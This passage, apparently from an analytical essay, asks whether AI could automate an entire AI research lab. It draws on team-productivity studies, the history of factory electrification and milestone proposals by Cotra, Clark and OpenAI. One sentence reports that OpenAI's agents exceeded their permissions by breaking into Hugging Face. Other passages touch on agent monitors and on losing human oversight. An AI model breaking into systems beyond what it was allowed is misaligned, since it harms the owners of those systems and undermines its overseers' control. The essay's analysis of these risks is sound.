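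Of these findings, this one most strongly supports the importance of individual researchers. The surviving scientists were established faculty members rather than the star's trainees, yet nobody else made up for the loss of the star's contribution. If 47 co-authors each lost 5% to 8% of their output, the total loss would equal the whole output of two to four of them, in addition to the star's own. As defenders of the milestones would expect, an AI that matched the best researcher and worked with every team might raise its collaborators' output by a similar amount.

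*Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) used American tax and patent records from 1996 to 2012 to follow inventors whose co-inventor had died early. A 2015 draft by Jaravel and colleagues counts 4,714 such deaths. Eight years after the death, the surviving inventors earned 4% less than they otherwise would have, and their patent output, weighted by citations, was down 15%.

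Jaravel and colleagues ruled out disruption at the employer, lost contacts, and the loss of guidance from a more accomplished colleague as main causes of the decline. It came from close-knit teams, whose members became more valuable to one another the longer they worked together. Two inventors of ordinary talent can therefore be more capable together than either would be with a new partner.

The two studies are compatible if ideas and teamwork spread differently. A scientist can use a star's ideas without working closely with the star, whereas partners learn to work together only by doing it. Critics of the milestones can cite the study of inventors, and defenders can cite the study of scientists.

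Neither study supports the strongest version of the critics' case, that most of an organisation's ability comes from how its members work together. The inventors lost only 15% of their patents. If a lab lost a similar 15% by filling its jobs with AI, a 25-fold speedup would still be a 21-fold one. That illustrative figure is probably too hopeful, because very few people left or moved at a time in each study. A surgeon at an unfamiliar hospital can ask a nurse where things are, but a lab that replaced its whole staff at once would have nobody who knew.

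### Motors in old factories

Surgeons and inventors mostly work in organisations whose design stays the same. American factories took decades to change their design when they switched from steam to electricity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economist David (1990) used this history to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity. He warned that the comparison had many limitations if taken very literally.

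Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how the factories powered their machines. A steam engine or water wheel turned long iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines below. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire factory.

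American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. At first they mostly replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts.

In the 1890s, some factories began using several motors, each turning a short shaft for one group of machines. They could then switch off a group that wasn't in use, which typically saved 20% to 25% of the coal. But fuel made up only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so the saving hardly affected the product's price.

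The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft. With no belts overhead, cranes could move materials anywhere in the building, and the rooms were cleaner and better lit. In 1901, a professor of engineering summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20% or 30% with the same machines, floor space and workers. These reports came from early users, who probably had the most to gain. The superintendent of a locomotive works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power.

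| Year | Share of power for machinery that came from electric motors | How factories mostly used the motors |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | In place of the steam engine, or one for each group of machines |
| 1909 | 25% | One for each group of machines |
| 1919 | 53% | One for each group, with individual motors spreading |
| 1929 | 78% | One for each machine |

These shares come from Devine. Horsepower figures from Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing*, give slightly higher shares for the last two years listed, 55% and 82%.

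Factory productivity tracked changes in layout more closely than the adoption of electric motors. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that for about three decades manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than its capital and labour inputs. Between 1919 and 1929, it grew more than 5% a year faster. Electric motors already supplied over half of factory power in 1919, before most of this gain occurred.

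David and Wright attribute the productivity surge to electrification and changes in the labor market together. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and hourly industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. Employers hired more carefully, and fewer workers left. The productivity figures alone therefore don't measure the value of a new factory layout.

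A drop-in remote worker resembles the motor in the basement at Taftville. It is easy to adopt because nothing around it has to change, but a company that changes nothing may miss most of what it could do. However, the first motors turned the old shafts at about the same speed as the steam engine had, while a superhuman coder would be far faster than the person it replaced. A lab could therefore gain a lot before reorganising anything, although roughly half of the multiplier that Kokotajlo and Lifland give such a coder depends on a new way of allocating chips.

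### Building the organisation around the AI

Electrification also suggests the best reply to the critics, that AI workers need not fit into the old lab at all. In his 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, the interview podcast host Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company in which AI does every job, including management. He assumes that AI can already do basically anything a person can, and is "25% sure" that his picture is roughly right.

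A company today can hire a talented engineer but usually can't get the colleagues and shared habits that made the engineer productive. Patel's company could copy a whole small team that had worked well together and put the copies on a thousand projects. If this worked, the losses that Groysberg and his co-authors measured could mostly disappear, because every star would arrive with the right teammates.

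Patel expects management to change even more. Copies of a single AI chief executive could replace Google's 30,000 middle managers, review every code change and plan every product. A central AI would collect what the copies learned, so it wouldn't depend on reports that people had filtered on the way up. He expects almost no miscommunication, and no employees who put their own interests before the company's.

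He also uses an argument from the writer Gwern Branwen about why the best companies don't take over every market. Companies compete and vary, but they can't reproduce, because a second version of a company has to hire different people. An AI company could copy itself, change one thing and keep whichever version did better. In this way it could search for a good way to organise itself, much as researchers search for a good algorithm.

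This reply is strongest against losses caused by unfamiliarity. A surgeon has to learn each hospital in person, while a lab could train one AI agent in its ways of working and then copy it, as Aschenbrenner expects. The time spent on training would hardly matter when spread over so many copies.

Familiarity also has to be kept up to date. After a month on separate projects, the copies would know different things and would have to share what they had learned. Patel suggests they could do this through summaries, the numerical representations inside the model, or direct changes to its weights. The forum in the trial by Chen and colleagues is much closer to how human researchers share results than to the merging minds Patel describes.

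A lab in takeoff would also keep replacing its AI workers. The inventors in the study by Jaravel and colleagues gained from years of working together, but a new model might replace the old one after a few months, and later after a few weeks. The lab could give the new model its predecessor's notes and logs, but anything the old model had learned but not recorded would be lost unless the lab found a way to transfer it. The studies of people offer little guidance here, because companies seldom replace all their workers at once and then do so again a few months later.

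Copying helps less with ideas. The star scientists had given their colleagues ideas that nobody else supplied. A lab could put a copy of its AI star on every team and would never lose one to death. But a lab with only copies of the star would lack diversity, a problem Kokotajlo and Lifland try to account for. It could instead train several different models, though these would be harder to merge.

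Reviewers who are copies of the author have a similar problem. If the same system writes the code, checks it and decides whether to use it, one blind spot can affect every stage. Patel's claim that nobody in the company would work against its interests also assumes that the original AI's goals match the company's. OpenAI's agents went beyond what the company allowed when they broke into Hugging Face, and copies of such an agent would have the same fault.

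Patel himself sees a conflict between the AI managers, who would know everything about the company, and the shareholders, who would know no more than they do now. He also thinks even a very efficient company needs an outside test of its plans, which markets provide through profit and loss. An AI lab would need such a test too, and customers would still take time to find out whether a new model was good.

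The findings about people apply almost unchanged wherever people remain in the lab. Human scientists who direct AI agents have to learn what the agents do well and when to distrust them. The lab can't copy a supervisor who has learned this, as it could copy an agent adapted to its supervisor. If people stayed in charge of research, they would have to learn this again with every new model, a difficulty that a lab run entirely by AI would avoid.

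Some redesign has begun. For example, Anthropic uses an automated monitor for its agents. Like the satellite receiver, it does what the organisation needs without taking over anyone's old job.

### How long a redesign would take

Factories needed about 45 years to get from the first motors to the arrangement of 1929. Most of that delay wasn't thinking time, so thinking 25 times faster would not have cut it to less than two years. David and Wright attribute the slow pace before the 1920s largely to old factories that still worked and weren't worth replacing. Devine adds that machines had to change as well. In 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models for individual motors. Cheap power from electric utilities also came late. One shoe factory in Maine was still using a motor to turn its old shafts in 1962.

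AI labs have fewer obstacles of this kind. Most of their procedures exist as code, documents and habits, and AI workers could rewrite the code and documents in a day. The chips can usually stay where they are. Manufacturers often waited for a new building before they changed the layout, and a lab could similarly build an AI-run group alongside its existing teams, though the new group would need some of the lab's chips.

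Finding out which arrangement works is harder. Suppose a lab needs 20 rounds of trial and error. In each round, it spends a week planning a change and then waits to see the effect. The table gives illustrative total times with planning at human speed and at 25 times that speed.

| What the lab waits for in each round | Wait | Total with human planners | Total with AI planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quick test on a small project | 1 day | 160 days | 26 days |
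| A week of ordinary work | 7 days | 280 days | 146 days |
| A full training run | 60 days | 1,340 days | 1,206 days |

Fast AI planners finish the redesign in under four weeks if each round needs only a quick test. If each round needs a full training run, they take more than three years and save only a tenth of the time. A change to code review probably needs only a quick test. A change in how the lab decides what to put into its next big model may need a full training run, because a mistake could stay hidden until the model is finished.

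Patel's company would try many arrangements at once, which reduces the number of rounds. This works well for small tests, but five full training runs side by side would each get a fifth of the chips, so each would take longer or produce a smaller model.

A lab that kept its old structure until late in takeoff could follow the later, steeper path of the lab with ten functions. It could avoid some of that delay by redesigning early, but it would then be organised around AI workers that couldn't yet do all of its work.

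## Tests for automation of a whole lab

A lab that has reorganised around AI would need a way to tell whether the AI can run it. Forecasters and AI companies have described several milestones for automating a whole lab, or something close to it.

### Removing the people

The most direct test is to take people away and see how much the lab slows down. In early 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, defined full automation of AI research as the point when the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%, a threshold she called arbitrary. In *Six Milestones for AI Automation*, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she later described three thresholds that cover the whole range.

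She explains the lowest threshold with farming. Without machines, yields would probably fall by well over 90%. But if nobody could do farm work, the tractors would sit unused and output would fall to zero. So farm machinery is enormously useful but not "adequate" in her sense.

| Threshold | First point at which | When Cotra expects it for AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Removing people cuts output by less than 100% | Within a couple of years, if not already |
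| Parity | Removing the AI slows progress more than removing all the people | Perhaps a couple of years after adequacy |
| Supremacy | Removing people raises productivity | Within another year |

The six milestones come from applying these thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which includes chip factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI systems.

Cotra thinks AI had not reached adequacy in research when she wrote. She expects that if agents replaced everyone, they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She isn't certain, because tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might still advance the field a little over several years. No lab would hand over its research to AI that could barely do it, so AI could reach adequacy without anyone noticing.

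Parity applies the layoff test for the automated coder to all of AI research. A lab reaches parity when its AI working without people becomes as fast as its people working without AI, so it could still lose most of its speed if its staff left. The numbers in the table below are illustrative, with the speed of people working without AI set to 1.

| Lab's speed with people and AI | Loss from removing people when parity arrives | AI's speed alone if the loss is 25% | AI's speed alone if the loss is 5% |
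|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 80% | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| 25 | 96% | 19 | 24 |

Parity could come partly from people getting worse at working alone, for example because nobody has read the lab's code for a year.

Greenblatt uses a slightly different definition in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He compares firing everyone who can program or has done machine learning research with going back to the AI of 2020, which avoids the question of what an AI lab would do with no AI at all. He gives a 30% chance of parity by the end of 2028, and perhaps 26% for full automation, which he defines as a slowdown of only about 5%. His median for parity is early 2031, and he reports Cotra's as early 2030.

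### How a removal test could go wrong

A lab could first test one function, such as code review. It would send the reviewers on leave for a fixed period, keep its chips and budget the same, and compare its progress with the months before. Moving the reviewers to other teams would spoil the comparison, since their work there could hide any slowdown caused by their absence from code review.

Something like this has happened on a small scale. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell as researchers turned to coding agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions. OpenAI doesn't report any effect on the pace of research, and the team's staff were still available if an agent failed.

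A lab that passes the test for each function separately could still fail when all functions are tested together. Human reviewers may catch AI engineers' mistakes, and human engineers may notice what AI reviewers miss, so the lab might manage without either group but not without both. The final test would therefore have to remove all human staff at once.

The test would also have to continue after the AI has finished any experiments the human staff planned. Suppose a lab normally makes 10 units of progress a month, and its staff leave behind three months' worth of well-chosen experiments. The AI carries these out at full speed, but makes only 4 units a month once it has to choose its own. A test that ended within the first three months would miss this slowdown.

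| Months without people | Normal progress | Progress without people | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 0% |
| 5 | 50 | 38 | 24% |
| 6 | 60 | 42 | 30% |
| 12 | 120 | 66 | 45% |

Under Cotra's 25% standard, this lab passes a one-month trial and even a five-month trial, but clearly fails a one-year trial. Its monthly progress is 60% below normal from the fourth month on, so the pace at the end of a trial is more informative than the average pace.

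Plans can last much longer than three months. Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* recounts how the software company Scalyr lost its largest customer and struggled to find new ones. Its leaders took months to decide that its real strength was processing large amounts of data quickly and cheaply, and the company then spent years building on that strength. A removal test during those years would mostly have measured how well AI could carry out a decision people had already made.

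A short trial can also be too harsh. Agents might fail in the first month because the lab's records and procedures suit people, then do well after changing them to suit AI. A year-long trial would give agents time to make those changes, but the lab would have better AI by the end. In a takeoff that lasts about a year, the result would come too late to serve as a warning.

The work may also change. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes an "expanding pie", in which progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. A lab might then pass a removal test one year and fail it the next.

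Taking the AI away instead would show how much the lab depends on it. OpenAI's restrictions in August 2026 hint at what might happen. On 7 August, the company confined its Astra model to more secure research environments because of early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the next week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures measure chip use, so they don't show whether research slowed. They do suggest that a lab deprived of one model will quickly turn to others, and that a test that removed only the best model would understate how much the lab relies on AI.

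Removing all the people would be dangerous as well as expensive, because nobody would be left to stop a harmful run. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes a smaller comparison, in which people alone, AI alone and mixed teams do the same research tasks. If AI alone did best, people would no longer be adding anything to those tasks. If the mixed teams did best and their people had mainly reviewed the AI's work, the result would show that review still helps. It would show little about review if everyone had worked separately. Any of these results would depend on how good the people were, and would apply to a project rather than a lab.

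Cotra's 25% definition leaves executives, lawyers and the board in place, so a lab could meet it without being fully automated. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes a much stricter milestone, which is met when a population of AI systems could survive and grow indefinitely without people. Cotra considers this plausible within 5 to 10 years. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee replies that it might never happen. Even if AI ran the research at every lab, it could fail this test for decades because it couldn't repair a power station.

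### An AI system that builds its successor

A lab could also keep its staff and ask whether one AI system can produce the next without them. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimates about a 60% chance that a frontier model will be able to train its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028, and a 30% chance for 2027. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, he will conclude that the current approach to AI has a fundamental deficiency that only human invention can fix.

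Clark doesn't think AI can yet come up with radically new ideas, but he doubts that it needs to. In his account, researchers mostly advance the field by making a working system bigger and fixing what breaks. AI that could do only this would still improve itself, though more slowly. He expects the first demonstration, possibly within a year or two, to involve a model well behind the frontier, because frontier models cost far more and depend on the work of many people.

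Agents have already been tested on one stage of the process in PostTrainBench, where an agent receives a small open model that has only been pre-trained and trains it further to do well on a particular test. By April 2026 the best agents scored between 25% and 28%, according to Clark, while the versions trained by the models' own developers scored 51%. Newer agents may have narrowed that gap. The agents start with a finished base model and a fixed test, so they don't have to decide what the next model should be good at.

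Building a complete successor would require working hand-offs between data, code, training and evaluation, so the end-to-end test addresses the critics' objections more directly than any test of a coder or researcher. However, its result depends heavily on the details of the test.

One problem is deciding what counts as human involvement. People will have written the earlier training code, collected much of the data and built the evaluations. An AI system that reran its developers' recipe with more chips would produce a better successor without doing much research. But a lab that required a person to approve each big run could never pass a test that allowed no human involvement, even if its AI did everything else. The forecasting firm FutureSearch gives a 43% chance that an automation milestone will be met, and attributes the figure to deep ambiguity over whether one announcement describes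 a system "autonomous" enough to qualify.

Clark's wording varies. At the start of his essay, the system "could plausibly" build its successor, which a lab could claim without attempting it. Later in the essay, the model is able to do it. In Anthropic's June version, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), each Claude could build the next. Such a repeated process would be much stronger evidence than a single success.

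Repetition matters because small faults can accumulate over generations. Clark gives the example of a safety technique that is 99.9% accurate. If the errors compound, its accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and about 60% after 500.

The test also has no time limit. An AI system that took five years to build a slightly better successor would pass, even though people could have done it in a few months. A useful version would require the system to build a successor that is better by a stated margin, using no more time and compute than the human staff would need, and then require the successor to do the same.

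### A doubled rate of progress

Anthropic's threshold, a sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI, measures only the lab's output. This avoids arguments about job descriptions and takes into account the effects of hand-offs, reviews and approvals. Meeting the threshold would show that AI had sped up the whole lab, but not that the lab could run without people. METR's October assessment found that the pace had roughly doubled while people were still involved in every area.

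A lab can also automate nearly all its labour and still miss the threshold. Under Greenblatt's rule, a doubling takes researchers who are about 3.5 times as productive, and Kwa thinks this would basically require AI to automate more than 90% of coding.

The rule gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute the rest, and assumes an elasticity of 1 between them. A lower elasticity makes the threshold harder to reach. If labour becomes L times as productive and compute stays the same, the speed of research is

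R = [0.55 × L^((s−1)/s) + 0.45]^(s/(s−1))

where s is the elasticity. The next table gives illustrative results.

| Elasticity between labour and compute | Labour productivity needed to double the pace | Fastest possible pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 times | No limit |
| 0.87 (used in the AI Futures Model) | 3.7 times | About 210 times |
| 0.5 | 11 times | 2.2 times |
| 0.4 | Impossible | 1.7 times |

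With an elasticity of 0.4, a lab could have unlimited perfect AI researchers and never reach the threshold, so anyone relying on a doubling as the warning sign would miss whole-lab automation.

Growth in compute doesn't count towards the threshold either. Kwa calculates that tripling a lab's compute every year increases its effective research input by about 1.6 times a year. The world outside the lab would experience the combined acceleration, whatever share of it came from AI labour.

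The two causes are difficult to separate. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests tracking how much less compute a lab needs each year to reach a given score. But some algorithms bring larger efficiency gains at larger scale. In a comparison the paper cites, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times as large. A lab that only bought more chips could therefore appear to have found better algorithms. The measure would also fail to show that the best score had stopped rising, since the compute needed to reach 50% can keep falling while the best score stays at 75%.

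Google DeepMind has separate warning levels for automating machine learning research and for accelerating it. FutureSearch reports that the company's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached. Separate levels make sense because a lab can reach either one first.

### AI that does the work of an organisation

In 2024, OpenAI put the organisation itself at the top of its scale of progress. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the five levels from an internal document:

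1. Chatbots, which can converse.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which can take actions.
4. Innovators, which can aid in invention.
5. Organisations, which can do the work of an organisation.

Metz and Ghaffary (2024) reported that executives and other senior leaders had drawn up the levels and considered them a work in progress.

The fifth level refers to a whole organisation, which is the right unit for the critics' question, but it doesn't come with a test. "The work of an organisation" could mean that of a five-person design studio or a frontier lab. One possible test is to give an AI system the same budget, purpose and starting assets as a comparable human organisation and compare their results after a few years. A pass would be good evidence that AI could coordinate its own work, but weak evidence about AI labs if the organisation had a simple, stable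 business. AI could also do all the work while people still owned the organisation and gave it orders. As Axios points out, none of the five levels refers to AI acting on its own initiative without human direction.

Parts of the fifth level may also arrive before the fourth is complete. Agents already supervise other agents on large software projects, but Clark thinks AI cannot yet produce radical new ideas.

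OpenAI currently aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its *Research acceleration* describes a system that works under human supervision on deep learning and AI safety. That wording describes a single role, so the company could reach its goal without passing a removal or end-to-end test. Heaven (2026) reports a larger ambition in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*. The 2028 system would consist of many agents, and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki imagines an entire research lab inside a data centre.

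OpenAI writes that a failure anywhere in the research process "can constrain the entire loop", and that the pace of progress will probably not increase as much as its figures for code and experiments.

### What a lab could record now

A lab can learn something about whole-lab automation without stopping all human work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 measures, several of which cover things that tests of individual roles leave out.

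| Record | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Actions AI may take with and without human approval | How much authority the lab has given to AI | Approval may be a formality |
| AI's part in starting training runs, dividing compute and releasing models | Whether people still make the main decisions | Staff may play down AI's part, and the decisions may be bad |
| How researchers spend their time, logged by software | Whether people have moved from doing research to checking it | The software misses thinking done away from the screen |
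| Number and seniority of researchers | Whether the lab needs fewer people | Companies also hire and fire for other reasons |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Whether the lab is replacing labour with AI | Dearer chips would raise the share too |

The first two records matter most for assessing authority, which no benchmark measures. The time log could narrow estimates of the elasticity between coding and other research work. Kwa had to estimate this elasticity because Anthropic hasn't published how its researchers divide their time.

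Some of this information is hard to interpret even when a company publishes it. OpenAI sorted the tokens (fragments of text) its agents produced by type of research work and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. But rewriting a training system can take millions of tokens, while a decision to abandon the project takes one sentence, so a small share of planning tokens doesn't prove that people make the decisions.

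Benchmarks are easy to interpret but don't cover the work that matters most here. Toner and colleagues rank research tasks from engineering up through running experiments and generating ideas to strategy and leadership. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. Realistic ones would need a copy of a lab's code, data and past experiments, which only the labs have. The trial with unpublished NeurIPS questions has since tested idea generation on a small scale, but not leadership.

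The workshop report also warns that new data may not settle the argument between people who expect rapid progress and people who expect a plateau. Its co-authors include Greenblatt and Newman, who had argued about the milestones in April 2025. The first group can blame a failure on poor software tools and predict that better ones will fix it, while the second can respond to a success by saying that AI has automated only the tasks that are unusually easy to specify and check. A year-long removal test would be harder to explain away than another benchmark score, though both sides would have to agree beforehand on who leaves, what the lab must produce, and how large a slowdown counts as failure.
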